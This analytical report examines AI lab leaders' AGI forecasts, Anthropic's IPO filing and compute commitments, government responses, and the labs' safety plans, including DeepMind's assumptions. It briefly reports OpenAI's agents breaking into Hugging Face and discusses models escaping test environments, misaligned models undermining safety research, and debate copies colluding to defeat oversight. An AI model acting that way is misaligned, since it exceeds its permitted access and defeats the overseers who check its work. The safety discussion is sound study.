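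Beliefs that the leaders held before there was much money to make are a better test of their sincerity. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that his group at OpenAI was measuring scaling trends when models cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and forecast that the trends would continue up to $10 billion. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, quotes him on the company's beginnings: "We didn't have any idea about how we would make money." Both are recollections by someone who has since succeeded. The 2020 scaling paper is firmer evidence because anybody could read it at the time, although it forecast prediction error and gave no date for AGI. Together, these sources make it unlikely that Amodei invented his belief in scaling to raise money, but he may still have chosen the most exciting date he could honestly defend.

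Private messages could reveal a gap between what leaders say and what they think. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public an email that Altman sent to the company's board on 1 October 2022, which Willison reproduces. Altman proposed that OpenAI soon release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before a competitor did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". He was planning a public release partly for its effect on rivals' fundraising, so it is reasonable to suspect that he chooses public statements in the same way. But he expressed no doubt about scaling in the email. If anything, he probably thought the field was valuable, since he was trying to keep rivals out of it.

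Actions that set a company back are harder to fake than words. Amodei says that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for about six months, just before ChatGPT came out, because it was unsure of the model's safety and didn't want to start a race. He thinks this had "real commercial consequences". OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The computing power it used for that kind of training fell sharply.

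Some restraint costs less than it appears to. On 7 August OpenAI put new security restrictions on Astra. The following week the number of chips working on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the number working on other models rose by 17.2%, which made up about 85% of the loss. Those percentages imply that Astra-class work had been using about a quarter of the chips in this group, and that the total fell by only about 2%. Calls for restraint cost even less. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules at the same time as his company announced the research intern. (A prospectus such as Anthropic's is better evidence than an interview, because investors can sue over false statements in it.)

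These actions suggest that the leaders think their technology is powerful and possibly dangerous. But the actions are weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, since a company would have reason to delay an unsafe chatbot whether AGI was coming in 2027 or 2040.

Even complete sincerity wouldn't make the dates accurate. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI's future at Cambridge University, told Barfield that people who are very optimistic about present methods are more likely to go and work for the companies pursuing them. That alone could produce near dates. Suppose that researchers' honest guesses about AGI centre on 2045, with a standard deviation of 10 years, and that the laboratories attract the most optimistic tenth. In a normal distribution the average member of that tenth is about 1.75 standard deviations from the middle, so the average guess inside the laboratories would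 be

2045 − 1.75 × 10 ≈ 2027

In this example, people at the laboratories would still predict 2027 if the true date were 2060, even though nobody is lying or trying to sell anything. Agreement among Altman, Amodei and their staff is therefore much weaker evidence than the same agreement among people chosen at random. The same effect may apply to sceptics. Researchers who doubt that scaling is enough have less reason to leave a university for a laboratory, which may help to explain the AAAI survey's results, since most of its respondents were academics.

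## How have the statements influenced investment and policy?

The labs' forecasts have helped them raise money. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on a pitch deck with which Anthropic hoped to raise up to $5 billion within two years. The company expected to spend $1 billion over 18 months on Claude-Next, a planned model ten times as capable as the best AI of the day. It told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

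The scaling laws don't imply that the leaders would soon be out of reach, but the pitch depended on that claim because it gave investors a reason to invest at once. If they had believed only that bigger models would be better, they could have waited, since training gets cheaper so quickly. The claim has held up only in part. The same few companies still train the best models, but none of the three laboratories has kept the lead in the market for long, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The article also cites an Epoch AI estimate that freely downloadable models trail closed ones by about four months.

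### From $1 billion to $895 billion

In 2025 Anthropic paid $7.33 billion for computing and cloud capacity and took in nearly $4.6 billion in revenue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). It therefore spent about $1.60 on compute for each dollar of revenue. In the first half of 2026 it paid almost $9 billion and took in $16.3 billion, or about 55 cents per dollar, based on figures in Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Revenue has grown faster than spending on compute, which is the best evidence so far that the spending can pay off.

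Anthropic has promised to spend far more, according to its S-1, the registration document that an American company files before it first sells shares to the public. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives the largest total, $895.4 billion, citing an amended S-1 dated 2 November. Other reports give totals as low as half of that because they count different contracts.

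| Total | Filing | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Draft seen in September | Planned spending on data centres and chips | Los Angeles Times |
| At least $417 billion | S-1, 26 October | Rent for chips and servers, agreed since late 2025 and due whatever happens to the business | Yeni Şafak |
| More than $475 billion | S-1, 26 October | Compute agreements over seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic can't cancel | Mint |
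| More than $750 billion | S-1, 26 October | The same agreements plus deals to lease chips | Mint |
| $895.4 billion | Amended S-1, 2 November | Purchases and leases, nearly all for compute | The Tech Portal |

In January 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman joined President Trump to announce Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. In 2026 OpenAI raised its projected spending on computing to around $750 billion through 2030, Mint reports. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, put the four companies' planned investment for that year at $725 billion, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans again.

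These sums overlap, so adding them together would count some money twice. Anthropic expects to pay Google and Amazon around $110 billion each, and both are building data centres partly to serve customers like it. Both also own shares in Anthropic and resell its models. According to Yeni Şafak, the International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" of falling share prices, debts that are harder to repay and promised revenue that never arrives if AI earns less than people expect.

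The overlap also makes some of the investment poor evidence that anyone believes in AGI. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that, alongside its listing, Anthropic raised $26 billion privately from seven companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and the chip manufacturer TSMC. A chip company that earns 50 cents on each dollar of sales would recover a $1 billion investment if it brought in $2 billion of extra orders, even if the shares became worthless.

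### Buying compute a year too early

A laboratory has to order computing capacity a year or two before it knows what its revenue will be. In his February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei explained why he wouldn't buy as much compute as his own forecasts call for. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. If he assumed this growth would continue and bought enough compute for $1 trillion in revenue, he said, the company would go bankrupt even if revenue reached $800 billion.

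His example leaves almost no room for error, but the argument still works with a wider margin. Suppose a company has revenue of $10 billion this year and expects $100 billion next year. It orders $60 billion of compute and has $20 billion of other costs. The amounts below are invented and in billions of dollars.

| What happens next year | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue grows tenfold, as expected | 100 | 20 |
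| It grows eightfold | 80 | 0 |
| It grows fivefold | 50 | −30 |
| The growth comes a year late | 10 | −70 |

In the last row, the forecast was wrong only about the date, but the company has lost seven times its annual revenue. Without large reserves or a very patient lender, it will fail before the growth arrives.

The danger comes from the speed of growth. If a company's costs are a share s of the revenue it expects, and it expects revenue to grow by a factor g, then a delay of one year leaves it with

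profit = expected revenue × (1/g − s)

Here s is 0.8. With g = 10, the company's loss equals 70% of the revenue it expected. If it had expected to grow by only 30%, the loss would be about 3%, which most businesses could survive. A laboratory that forecasts explosive growth therefore can't absorb the loss if its forecast is a year out.

Buying too little compute is costly too, because customers who can't get enough of one model will go to a rival. Economists usually explain the standard rule for this problem with a newspaper seller who must order copies before knowing how many people will want one. The seller should keep ordering until the chance of selling the last copy equals its cost divided by its price. PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44%, so serving customers costs about 56% of the price. By this rule, the company should order another unit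 of compute only if it has at least about a 56% chance of selling it.

Amodei put the chance of powerful AI by early 2029 at about 50%. So even if he means exactly what he says, Anthropic shouldn't buy compute that it could sell only if powerful AI arrives by then. This rule is a little too strict, because a laboratory can use spare chips for research or rent them out, but also too lenient, because it treats bankruptcy as just another loss.

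In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, The Tech Portal reports. If growth were delayed by a year and revenue stayed at that level, the company would take in about $68 billion over the year. It owes $69.8 billion on its commitments within twelve months. If its other costs are about $33 billion a year, in line with their share of costs in the first half, it would lose about $35 billion. That is roughly 15% of its reserves, which consist of the $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments it had at the end of September and about $105 billion more from the listing and private sale.

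Later years look harder to fund. If the remaining $826 billion falls due evenly over nine years, the yearly loss at the same revenue would be about $57 billion, and the money would run out about four and a half years after growth stopped. That margin is comfortable for a company that expects to transform the economy, and it suggests that Amodei has followed his own advice by planning purchases for much slower growth than his forecasts imply.

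The terms of the contracts matter as much as their size. Anthropic agreed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, or about $11 billion a year. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), it also agreed to pay SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, up to $120.5 billion in less than a third of that time, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. But either side can cancel the SpaceXAI deal with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic's firm obligation is nearer to three months' payments, or $9.3 billion. SpaceXAI, a competitor, can also use that clause to take away a large part of Anthropic's computing capacity in three months.

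### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's S-1 reports a loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but little of it reflects the cost of scaling. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) explains that most of the loss comes from notes that convert into shares. Those notes became worth more as investors valued the company more highly, and accounting rules counted the increase as a loss. The operating loss was $693 million.

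Anthropic effectively put the size of its market at $40 trillion a year, the estimated value of all the work that "knowledge workers" did in 2025. It also cited an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031, and said this was probably too low, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

If Amodei is right, IDC's estimate is far too low. World output was $118 trillion in 2025. Suppose that it grows by 3% a year until the end of 2028, and that powerful AI then raises growth to 10%, the bottom of the range Amodei has suggested. This would add about $59 trillion of output over 2029, 2030 and 2031, well over twice IDC's figure. IDC's estimate suits a prospectus because it is large enough to excite investors but doesn't require them to believe that AI will become as powerful as Amodei predicts.

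Anthropic was more specific about what would happen if its progress slowed. It says it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reports, and the price of processing text with AI has fallen 97% since the end of 2024. A company that kept selling the same model could be ruined by that fall, which is roughly sevenfold each year, somewhat slower than the tenfold annual fall in Altman's *Three Observations*.

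This makes Anthropic's income depend on continued progress, unlike that of most software companies. It also explains a position that can look hypocritical. Amodei wants the industry to slow down, while Anthropic warns in its S-1 that safety measures could put it at a disadvantage to less careful rivals. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company will slow frontier development only if everybody else does. If all the leading laboratories paused together, none would lose customers to the others, though the free models would have time to catch up.

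#### AI that builds AI

In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic ended a timeline with "closing the loop", the point at which agents can build and train their own successors, and dated it "20XX?". It warned that this might increase the risk of people losing control. Fortune (2026) described the essay as urging an industrywide pause just as the company prepared to go public.

Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that by October, closing the loop had gone from a distant possibility to the core of Anthropic's strategy. On his reading, the company says it will lose to its rivals if it does not close the loop.

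Investors heard the most hopeful version in a video that Anthropic released in November. In the part that Willison transcribed, co-founder Tom Brown calculates the company's "total effective compute" by multiplying the chips it has by its "compute multipliers", the ideas that get more computing out of each chip. The multipliers compound, so eight improvements of 1.2x each come to about 4.3x. As an example of AI speeding up the work, Brown said that a Claude model had got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days, with almost no human help. Adding a new kind of chip used to take dozens of engineers months.

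He added that Claude would be able to discover multipliers "entirely by itself", so their number would grow faster and faster. But according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic said in the amended S-1 that it doesn't currently expect to be able to use Claude *safely* to design and create new frontier models without meaningful human oversight. The two statements are compatible, because finding an efficiency is only one part of building a model. Still, an investor who saw only the video would expect more automation than the company says it can safely use.

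Multipliers also protect investors less than Brown implied, because they are an advantage only while competitors don't have them. If every laboratory finds the same 4x improvement and the price of AI falls to a quarter, Anthropic must sell four times as much to earn the same revenue from its chips, even though its contracts haven't changed.

#### A calmer tone, with 94 pages of risks

Most journalists found Anthropic's S-1 startling. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people within the company share this concern. Anthropic also warns that its models write a growing share of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*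 adds that a model that helps build its successors could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate".

Mowshowitz had the opposite complaint. He thinks the filing plays down the danger quite a lot, mentions extinction only briefly and treats controlling AI mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, so that Anthropic sounds as much like a normal company as possible.

His comparison of the S-1 with what Anthropic says elsewhere is more useful for judging what the company believes than the journalists' comparison with other prospectuses. According to Nolan, Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, which is far blunter than a warning that AI "could" pose existential risks. The number of pages proves little, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and a company that omitted a danger its own chief executive talks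 about would be easy to sue.

On the day of the listing, Amodei returned to the tone of the essays. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that he promised Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary", and wouldn't give in to business or political pressure. Shareholders would find it hard to stop him. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the co-founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and that a trust with no financial interest in the company chooses most of the directors.

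### How the market received it

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed, and raised $81.3 billion. That was more than the $75 billion SpaceX initially raised in June, but less than the $85.7 billion SpaceX reached after its underwriters bought extra shares, according to The Tech Portal. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, valuing the company at about $2 trillion, then fell to around $99, The Korea Times reports. Analysts at Morningstar put the fair value at $92 a share, while those at Melius Research set a two-year target of $155.

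PitchBook calculated earlier in the year that a valuation of $965 billion assumed revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. If the same proportions apply to $2 trillion, revenue would have to reach about $715 billion to $930 billion, growing by 80% to 92% a year from its third-quarter level. Few companies of this size have grown so quickly, but Anthropic grew much faster than that in 2026, and the revenue would be only about 2% of the $40 trillion market in the S-1. A buyer could pay $111.50 without expecting AGI, as long as they expected AI to keep taking over more office work.

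Sam Grelck, an analyst at Truist, said he wouldn't treat Anthropic's IPO "as a verdict on AI", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). Truist's study of 32 of the largest IPOs supports his caution, since shares in more than half of the companies fell by at least 50% at some point in their first year. In *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, Moran (2026) quotes Gavin Ezekowitz, an investor who thought the recent weakness of chip and infrastructure shares might mean that the market was moving on from "investment in compute at any cost" and would now judge AI companies by results. If so, investors are starting to ask for evidence that the spending is worth it, the claim for which the scaling laws provide the least evidence.

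OpenAI had also hoped to list in 2026. It filed confidentially in June, but later that month *The New York Times* reported that the listing would probably slip to 2027. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* (2026), Altman refused to accept a valuation below $1 trillion, and his advisers thought investors wouldn't pay that much. SpaceX's shares had just fallen from $202 to $153, and OpenAI was still making heavy losses.

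In September Altman gave a different reason. He said it was an "ill-advised moment" to go public and that OpenAI had a lot to do to meet "what is going to be required for safety and alignment", according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) took this to mean that markets weren't the reason.

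The order of events suggests that OpenAI's delay in going public was at least partly financial. The press reported the financial reasons in June, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would be public in 2027, or possibly earlier if business improved. That summer's safety problems were real and gave Altman another good reason to wait, but the delay had already begun.

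### Do statements move markets?

The sell-off of January 2025 is weaker evidence than it seems that claims about scaling move prices. On 27 January Nvidia lost about 17% of its value, some $590 billion, because investors feared that DeepSeek's cheap training had made large computers less necessary. But DeepSeek had published its cost figure a month earlier, and the market barely reacted until the company's app became popular. Nvidia regained about 9% the next day, before Amodei had published his essay arguing that cheaper training leads companies to spend more. His argument may have reassured people later, but it didn't cause the rebound.

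The episode does show that investors had already accepted the laboratories' general story that better AI required ever larger purchases of chips. Otherwise, a cheap Chinese model would have given them no reason to sell Nvidia. Years of statements may have built that belief gradually, an effect that a single day's prices can't show.

Measuring the effect of a single statement is nearly impossible. Suppose a share price normally moves by 3% a day and an optimistic remark from a laboratory's leader raises it by 1%. Averaging over n remarks reduces the random error to 3%/√n, so a researcher would need at least 36 remarks, each on a day with no other relevant news, for the effect to be twice the error. Such days are scarce because leaders tend to make their boldest claims when they launch a product or raise money.

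Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied the releases themselves and looked at bonds instead of shares. Their reasoning starts from how people save. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save today, and so has someone who expects to be dead. Either way borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract savings. In the simplest textbook model,

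r = ρ + γ × g

where r is the real interest rate, ρ measures people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption and γ is how strongly they prefer steady consumption over time. If γ is 1 and people come to expect growth of 10% a year instead of 2%, the real rate should rise by eight percentage points. A market that took near-term AGI seriously would therefore push long-term rates up sharply.

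They found instead that yields on long-term US government and corporate bonds typically fell around major model releases in 2023 and 2024, and stayed lower for weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation. In their model, the falls mean that investors either expected less growth or thought extreme outcomes, such as extinction or an end to scarcity, had become less likely.

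This is some evidence against the idea that AI announcements persuade markets that AGI is near, but it isn't conclusive. There were few releases, and other news also affects bond yields over several weeks. Prices respond only to surprises, so an impressive model could still lower traders' expectations if they had expected a better one. Shareholders can also be optimistic when bondholders are not, since a few companies could make huge profits without the whole economy growing faster.

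Prices react more visibly to business news than to leaders' statements. Shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell 13% in a day when news broke of the IPO delay, according to The Decoder. Amodei's call in September for slower progress had no obvious effect on Anthropic's ambitions, since the company was still seeking a valuation of $2 trillion at the end of that month. By late October the expected figure had dropped to about $1.5 trillion. Yeni Şafak links the drop to slowing growth, from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, and to fears that rival models are becoming interchangeable.

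The leaders' beliefs affect investment most directly through the contracts they sign, which create an obligation to spend. When Amodei commits $110 billion to Amazon, Amazon has a reason to build data centres whatever its shareholders think of AGI. Public statements help to raise the money for such contracts.

### A Commission president's forecast

In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued for an EU budget that could adapt to surprises. She told a conference on the budget that when governments negotiated the current one, people expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, and that the Commission now expected this in 2026.

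When asked for the supporting documents, the Commission cited statements by company leaders, including Amodei and Altman, as the source of the claim. In November 2025, dozens of scientists published an open letter asking von der Leyen to retract it. They regarded the leaders' statements as marketing by people with a financial interest in the outcome, and objected that she had presented them as an official expectation.

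The critics were right about the sourcing. Amodei had called his date for powerful AI a hunch, but in the speech it became something the Commission "expected". The comparison with 2050 was also misleading. Mid-century dates usually came from surveys of researchers, so part of the apparent 24-year jump probably came from asking different people.

Her forecast has nevertheless held up better than its sources gave reason to expect. In 2026 OpenAI's models solved open mathematical problems, and many people would say that this approaches human reasoning. Others would disagree because models still do badly at long tasks that require judgment, which they consider the main use of human reasoning. The word "approach" is vague enough to allow both opinions. The case for a flexible budget hardly depended on the date, since a government unsure whether AI will transform the economy in 2026 or 2046 has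 good reason to keep some money uncommitted.

### What Washington took from the laboratories

Anthropic's submission to the White House in March 2025, which forecast powerful AI by late 2026 or 2027, is a better test of influence because it contained specific requests. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration promised faster permits for data centres and power, which was consistent with Anthropic's request for 50 gigawatts of power. But Trump had declared an energy emergency and announced Stargate two months before the submission, so Anthropic was asking for something he already wanted.

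Anthropic had asked for tighter controls on chip exports, as Amodei had in his DeepSeek essay, and had drawn a public rebuke from Nvidia's chief executive, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). But in the same month as the Action Plan, the administration agreed to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China. The decision suggests that officials did not believe AI smarter than Nobel laureates was perhaps eighteen months away.

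GPT-5's lukewarm reception the next month gave some officials a reason to doubt that AGI was near. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote that predictions of a rapid takeoff had been wrong, because the leading models were clustering around similar scores instead of one pulling away. His colleague Sriram Krishnan said the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was now effectively disproved. Sacks had a point about the clustering, which also counts against Anthropic's 2023 pitch. But GPT-5 was a poor test of scaling, because it was probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5.

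In each of these cases, officials cited the evidence about AGI that supported what they already planned to do. Von der Leyen cited a near date for AGI to support a flexible budget, and the White House cited a disappointing launch to support selling American chips and models abroad. It is hard to find a decision in 2025 that a government would clearly have made differently without the forecasts.

Claims about AI's power can also make governments want more control over the companies that make those claims. Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the political risks for Anthropic's investors, along with the company's fight with the Pentagon. In February 2026 Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August,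 but in September an appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk.

The Korea Times suggests that AI, which had brought both economic growth and "doomsday warnings", arguably helped the Democrats to a large victory in the midterm elections of November 2026 because voters were sceptical about data centres. Investors soon worried about a crackdown by the new Congress. If one comes, spending on data centres will have done more to provoke it than any forecast of AGI.

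## How have the labs' safety teams planned around continued scaling?

Safety researchers have to choose their projects years before AGI exists, so they need a view on how it will be built. The safety teams at all three labs assume in their plans that scaling will continue, but they draw different conclusions from this.

### Two plans from 2023

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) calls rapid progress "a predictable consequence of the exponential increase in computation". In 2019, several of the company's founders thought progress might stop at any of five "walls": handling images as well as text, logical reasoning, speed of learning, carrying skills from one task to another, and long-term memory. By 2023 they considered images and logical reasoning solved. Hassabis and Sutskever still name versions of the other three as obstacles.

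Anthropic argued that safety research needs the largest models because some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on capable models. One such method is debate, in which copies of a model argue and a person judges. Anthropic acknowledged that training frontier models to study them may also speed up the race it worries about. The argument suits a company that sells frontier models, but it has some merit, because researchers can't learn much about containing a model that could escape its test environment by studying one too weak to do so.

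Anthropic didn't claim to know how hard AI safety is. If it is easy, existing training methods are nearly enough. If it is hard but solvable, research could determine whether AI turns out to be safe. If it is impossible, Anthropic sees its job as proving this and raising the alarm, so that the world can stop anyone from building dangerous systems. The company spreads its work across these possibilities. It also warned that the worst case might look like the best one until very powerful systems exist, so good behaviour by today's models is little evidence of which case is real.

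In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out, within four years, how to control AI much smarter than people. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team would get 20% of the compute that the company had "secured to date". The team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research (the study of how to make AI act as its developers intend) about as well as a person, and then use large amounts of compute to scale up that work, so that AI would do most of the research. To test its methods, OpenAI would deliberately train misaligned models and check that the methods caught them.

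OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. About half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never gave it the promised compute. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI then disbanded the team, according to TheBlaze's *OpenAI created the 'Superalignment' team to help keep 'superintelligent' AI safe*.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded. OpenAI's computing capacity grew so quickly that a fifth of what it had in 2023 was only about 2% of what it had by 2025. ("Secured" may have included chips on order, which would make the share larger.)

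### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

Google DeepMind has published a much more detailed plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which Legg co-authored. The researchers plan for a system that performs at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They concentrate on misuse, where a person uses AI to do harm, and misalignment, where the AI knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. They would release most technologies in stages and fix problems as they appeared, but they reject this approach for harms large enough to damage humanity, because it would be too late to act after the first one.

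Google DeepMind's "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train a model that pursues the goals they intend. They then limit what it can access and monitor what it does, as they would with an employee they don't trust.

The plan depends on five assumptions about how AI will develop.

| Assumption | What the plan takes from it | If it is false |
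|---|---|---|
| The current paradigm continues | Safety methods should fit into today's way of training models | If progress stalls, much of the work loses its purpose, but so does much of the danger. If another paradigm takes over, the team must rethink the plan |
| AI won't stop at human level | People can't judge the AI's work unaided, so AI must help them | People could judge the quality of the work, though perhaps not the volume |
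| Timelines are uncertain, and AGI by 2030 is plausible | The company needs methods it could apply at short notice | If AGI is certainly decades away, slower and more thorough research would have been a better choice |
| AI may accelerate its own development | AI must speed up safety research too | The team has more time than it planned for |
| Progress is approximately continuous | The team can prepare for the next few increases in scale and defer the rest | A dangerous ability may arrive before anybody has prepared for it |

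The paradigm assumption is the only one whose failure Shah and colleagues discuss in detail, though they also discuss the failure of the continuity assumption to some extent. The other entries in the last column are inferred from how the plan uses each assumption.

#### The paradigm

Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm as scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn them into abilities, and finding algorithms that do this more efficiently. This covers reasoning models and would probably cover a successor to the transformer. Their two examples of a rival paradigm are systems that hardly learn and uploaded human minds. So the breakthroughs Hassabis thinks are missing would not necessarily violate the assumption. The broad definition makes the assumption more likely to be true but less useful, because a new method within the paradigm could still make particular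 safety tools ineffective.

They note that compute for the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024, faster than mobile phone use grew at its peak (twofold a year). Better algorithms also halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months. They rely on a 2024 study of whether electricity, chips, data or the minimum time for each training step would stop this growth. In that study, Sevilla and colleagues found that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's, was feasible by 2030. At fourfold growth a year, that increase takes about 6.6 years.

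Shah and colleagues are less confident about each successive step of the argument. They consider it "strongly supported" that more compute, more data and better algorithms drove past progress. They see "solid evidence" that these inputs can keep growing, but only "reasonable support" for the claim that this growth will keep producing meaningful gains. Sceptics mainly dispute this last claim. OpenAI's 2026 loss figures have since strengthened the case for it, at least for prediction error.

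They also expect the paradigm to last because chips, engineers and investors are already committed to it. They concede that rising costs give investors more reason to look for cheaper alternatives. This has happened on a small scale at Sutskever's and LeCun's companies.

#### No human ceiling

Shah and colleagues looked for a principled reason why AI should stop improving at human level and found none. They point to systems that already exceed that level, though they call this evidence "somewhat anecdotal". The best chess program had a rating of 3643 in 2024, compared with a human record of 2882, which implies that it would score 98.8% against the strongest player in history. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any scientist.

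Chess has a clear winner, and experiments can check a predicted protein structure, so these examples are weaker evidence about work that is hard to grade, where Amodei has the most doubt. The assumption is still sensible for a safety plan, because preparing for superhuman AI that never arrives is a much smaller mistake than failing to prepare for superhuman AI that does.

People would use what DeepMind calls amplified oversight to supervise a model more knowledgeable than they are. For example, two copies of the model could show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. If one copy hides a mistake that the judge would miss, the other has an incentive to explain it. The method fails if the copies collude.

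#### Timelines

Shah and colleagues' main evidence that timelines are uncertain is that forecasts vary widely. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. That date was 2060 in a 2022 survey and 2047 a year later. A study of 95 older predictions about AI found that experts' predictions contradicted each other and looked no different from those of non-experts.

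Legg's forecast of a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 is much more definite than the paper he co-wrote, whose plan assumes only a real possibility that AGI arrives by 2030. The plan therefore favours "anytime" methods, which a company can quickly add to its existing training process if it has to.

#### Acceleration

To judge whether AI research could speed itself up, Shah and colleagues use a model from the economics of growth:

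growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the efficiency of AI software and I is research effort. β measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as software improves, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and θ is a constant. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, effort rises in proportion to A. Each doubling of efficiency then takes less time than the one before if r = λ/β is above 1.

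Economists have estimated r at 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. Estimates for several other kinds of software are mostly above 1, but the difference from 1 isn't statistically significant. Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling takes eight months. With r = 0.83, each doubling takes 12.5% longer than the last, so the tenth takes 23 months. With r = 1.1, each takes about 7% less time than the last, and the formula gives infinitely many doublings within ten years. Something would stop the growth before then, but both values of r are within two standard errors of the chess estimate, so the data are consistent with either a gradual slowdown or an explosion.

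The model also leaves out the chips that experiments need, which makes growth look too fast, and holds the number of chips fixed, which makes it look too slow. Shah and colleagues conclude only that rapid acceleration is plausible. If it happens, people won't have time to find and fix each new problem, so AI will have to do much of the safety research. They expect AI to help safety and capabilities research about equally at first, because both involve tasks such as running experiments and building datasets. They don't know whether that balance will last.

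#### Continuity

Much of the plan depends on continuity, the assumption that general abilities don't jump suddenly when compute, data and research effort rise gradually. It doesn't limit how fast abilities improve in calendar time, so the sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's loss figures doesn't contradict it, provided that compute and research effort also rose sharply.

Shah and colleagues can accept surprises that are small, rare or limited to a narrow skill. In one study they cite, researchers predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using one-twentieth of the compute. Single tasks are less predictable, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct in one step. In their two examples, that step was an increase in compute of about tenfold or more.

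They raise a good objection to some of their own evidence, which is that other researchers have shown that scoring the same answers on a smoother scale makes many sudden jumps disappear. But people often choose the smoother scale only after seeing the jump, and the danger usually depends on whether a model can complete a task, not on how close it comes.

Shah and colleagues also give continuity as their reason for deferring some problems. One is goal drift, in which a model's goals change because its understanding of the world changes while it works. They set this aside partly because models were bad at learning new skills within a session, and mentioned Chollet's ARC-AGI test, which he had designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, seventeen months later, make that reason much weaker. The results don't show that Astra's goals drift, but Shah and colleagues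 had said that researchers should watch for progress in learning within a session.

### How much more compute before the next test?

The labs turned plans like these into rules through their safety frameworks, published policies that specify which tests and safeguards apply as models grow more capable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares these frameworks and finds that they set conditions for halting development and call for tests during training and both before and after deployment.

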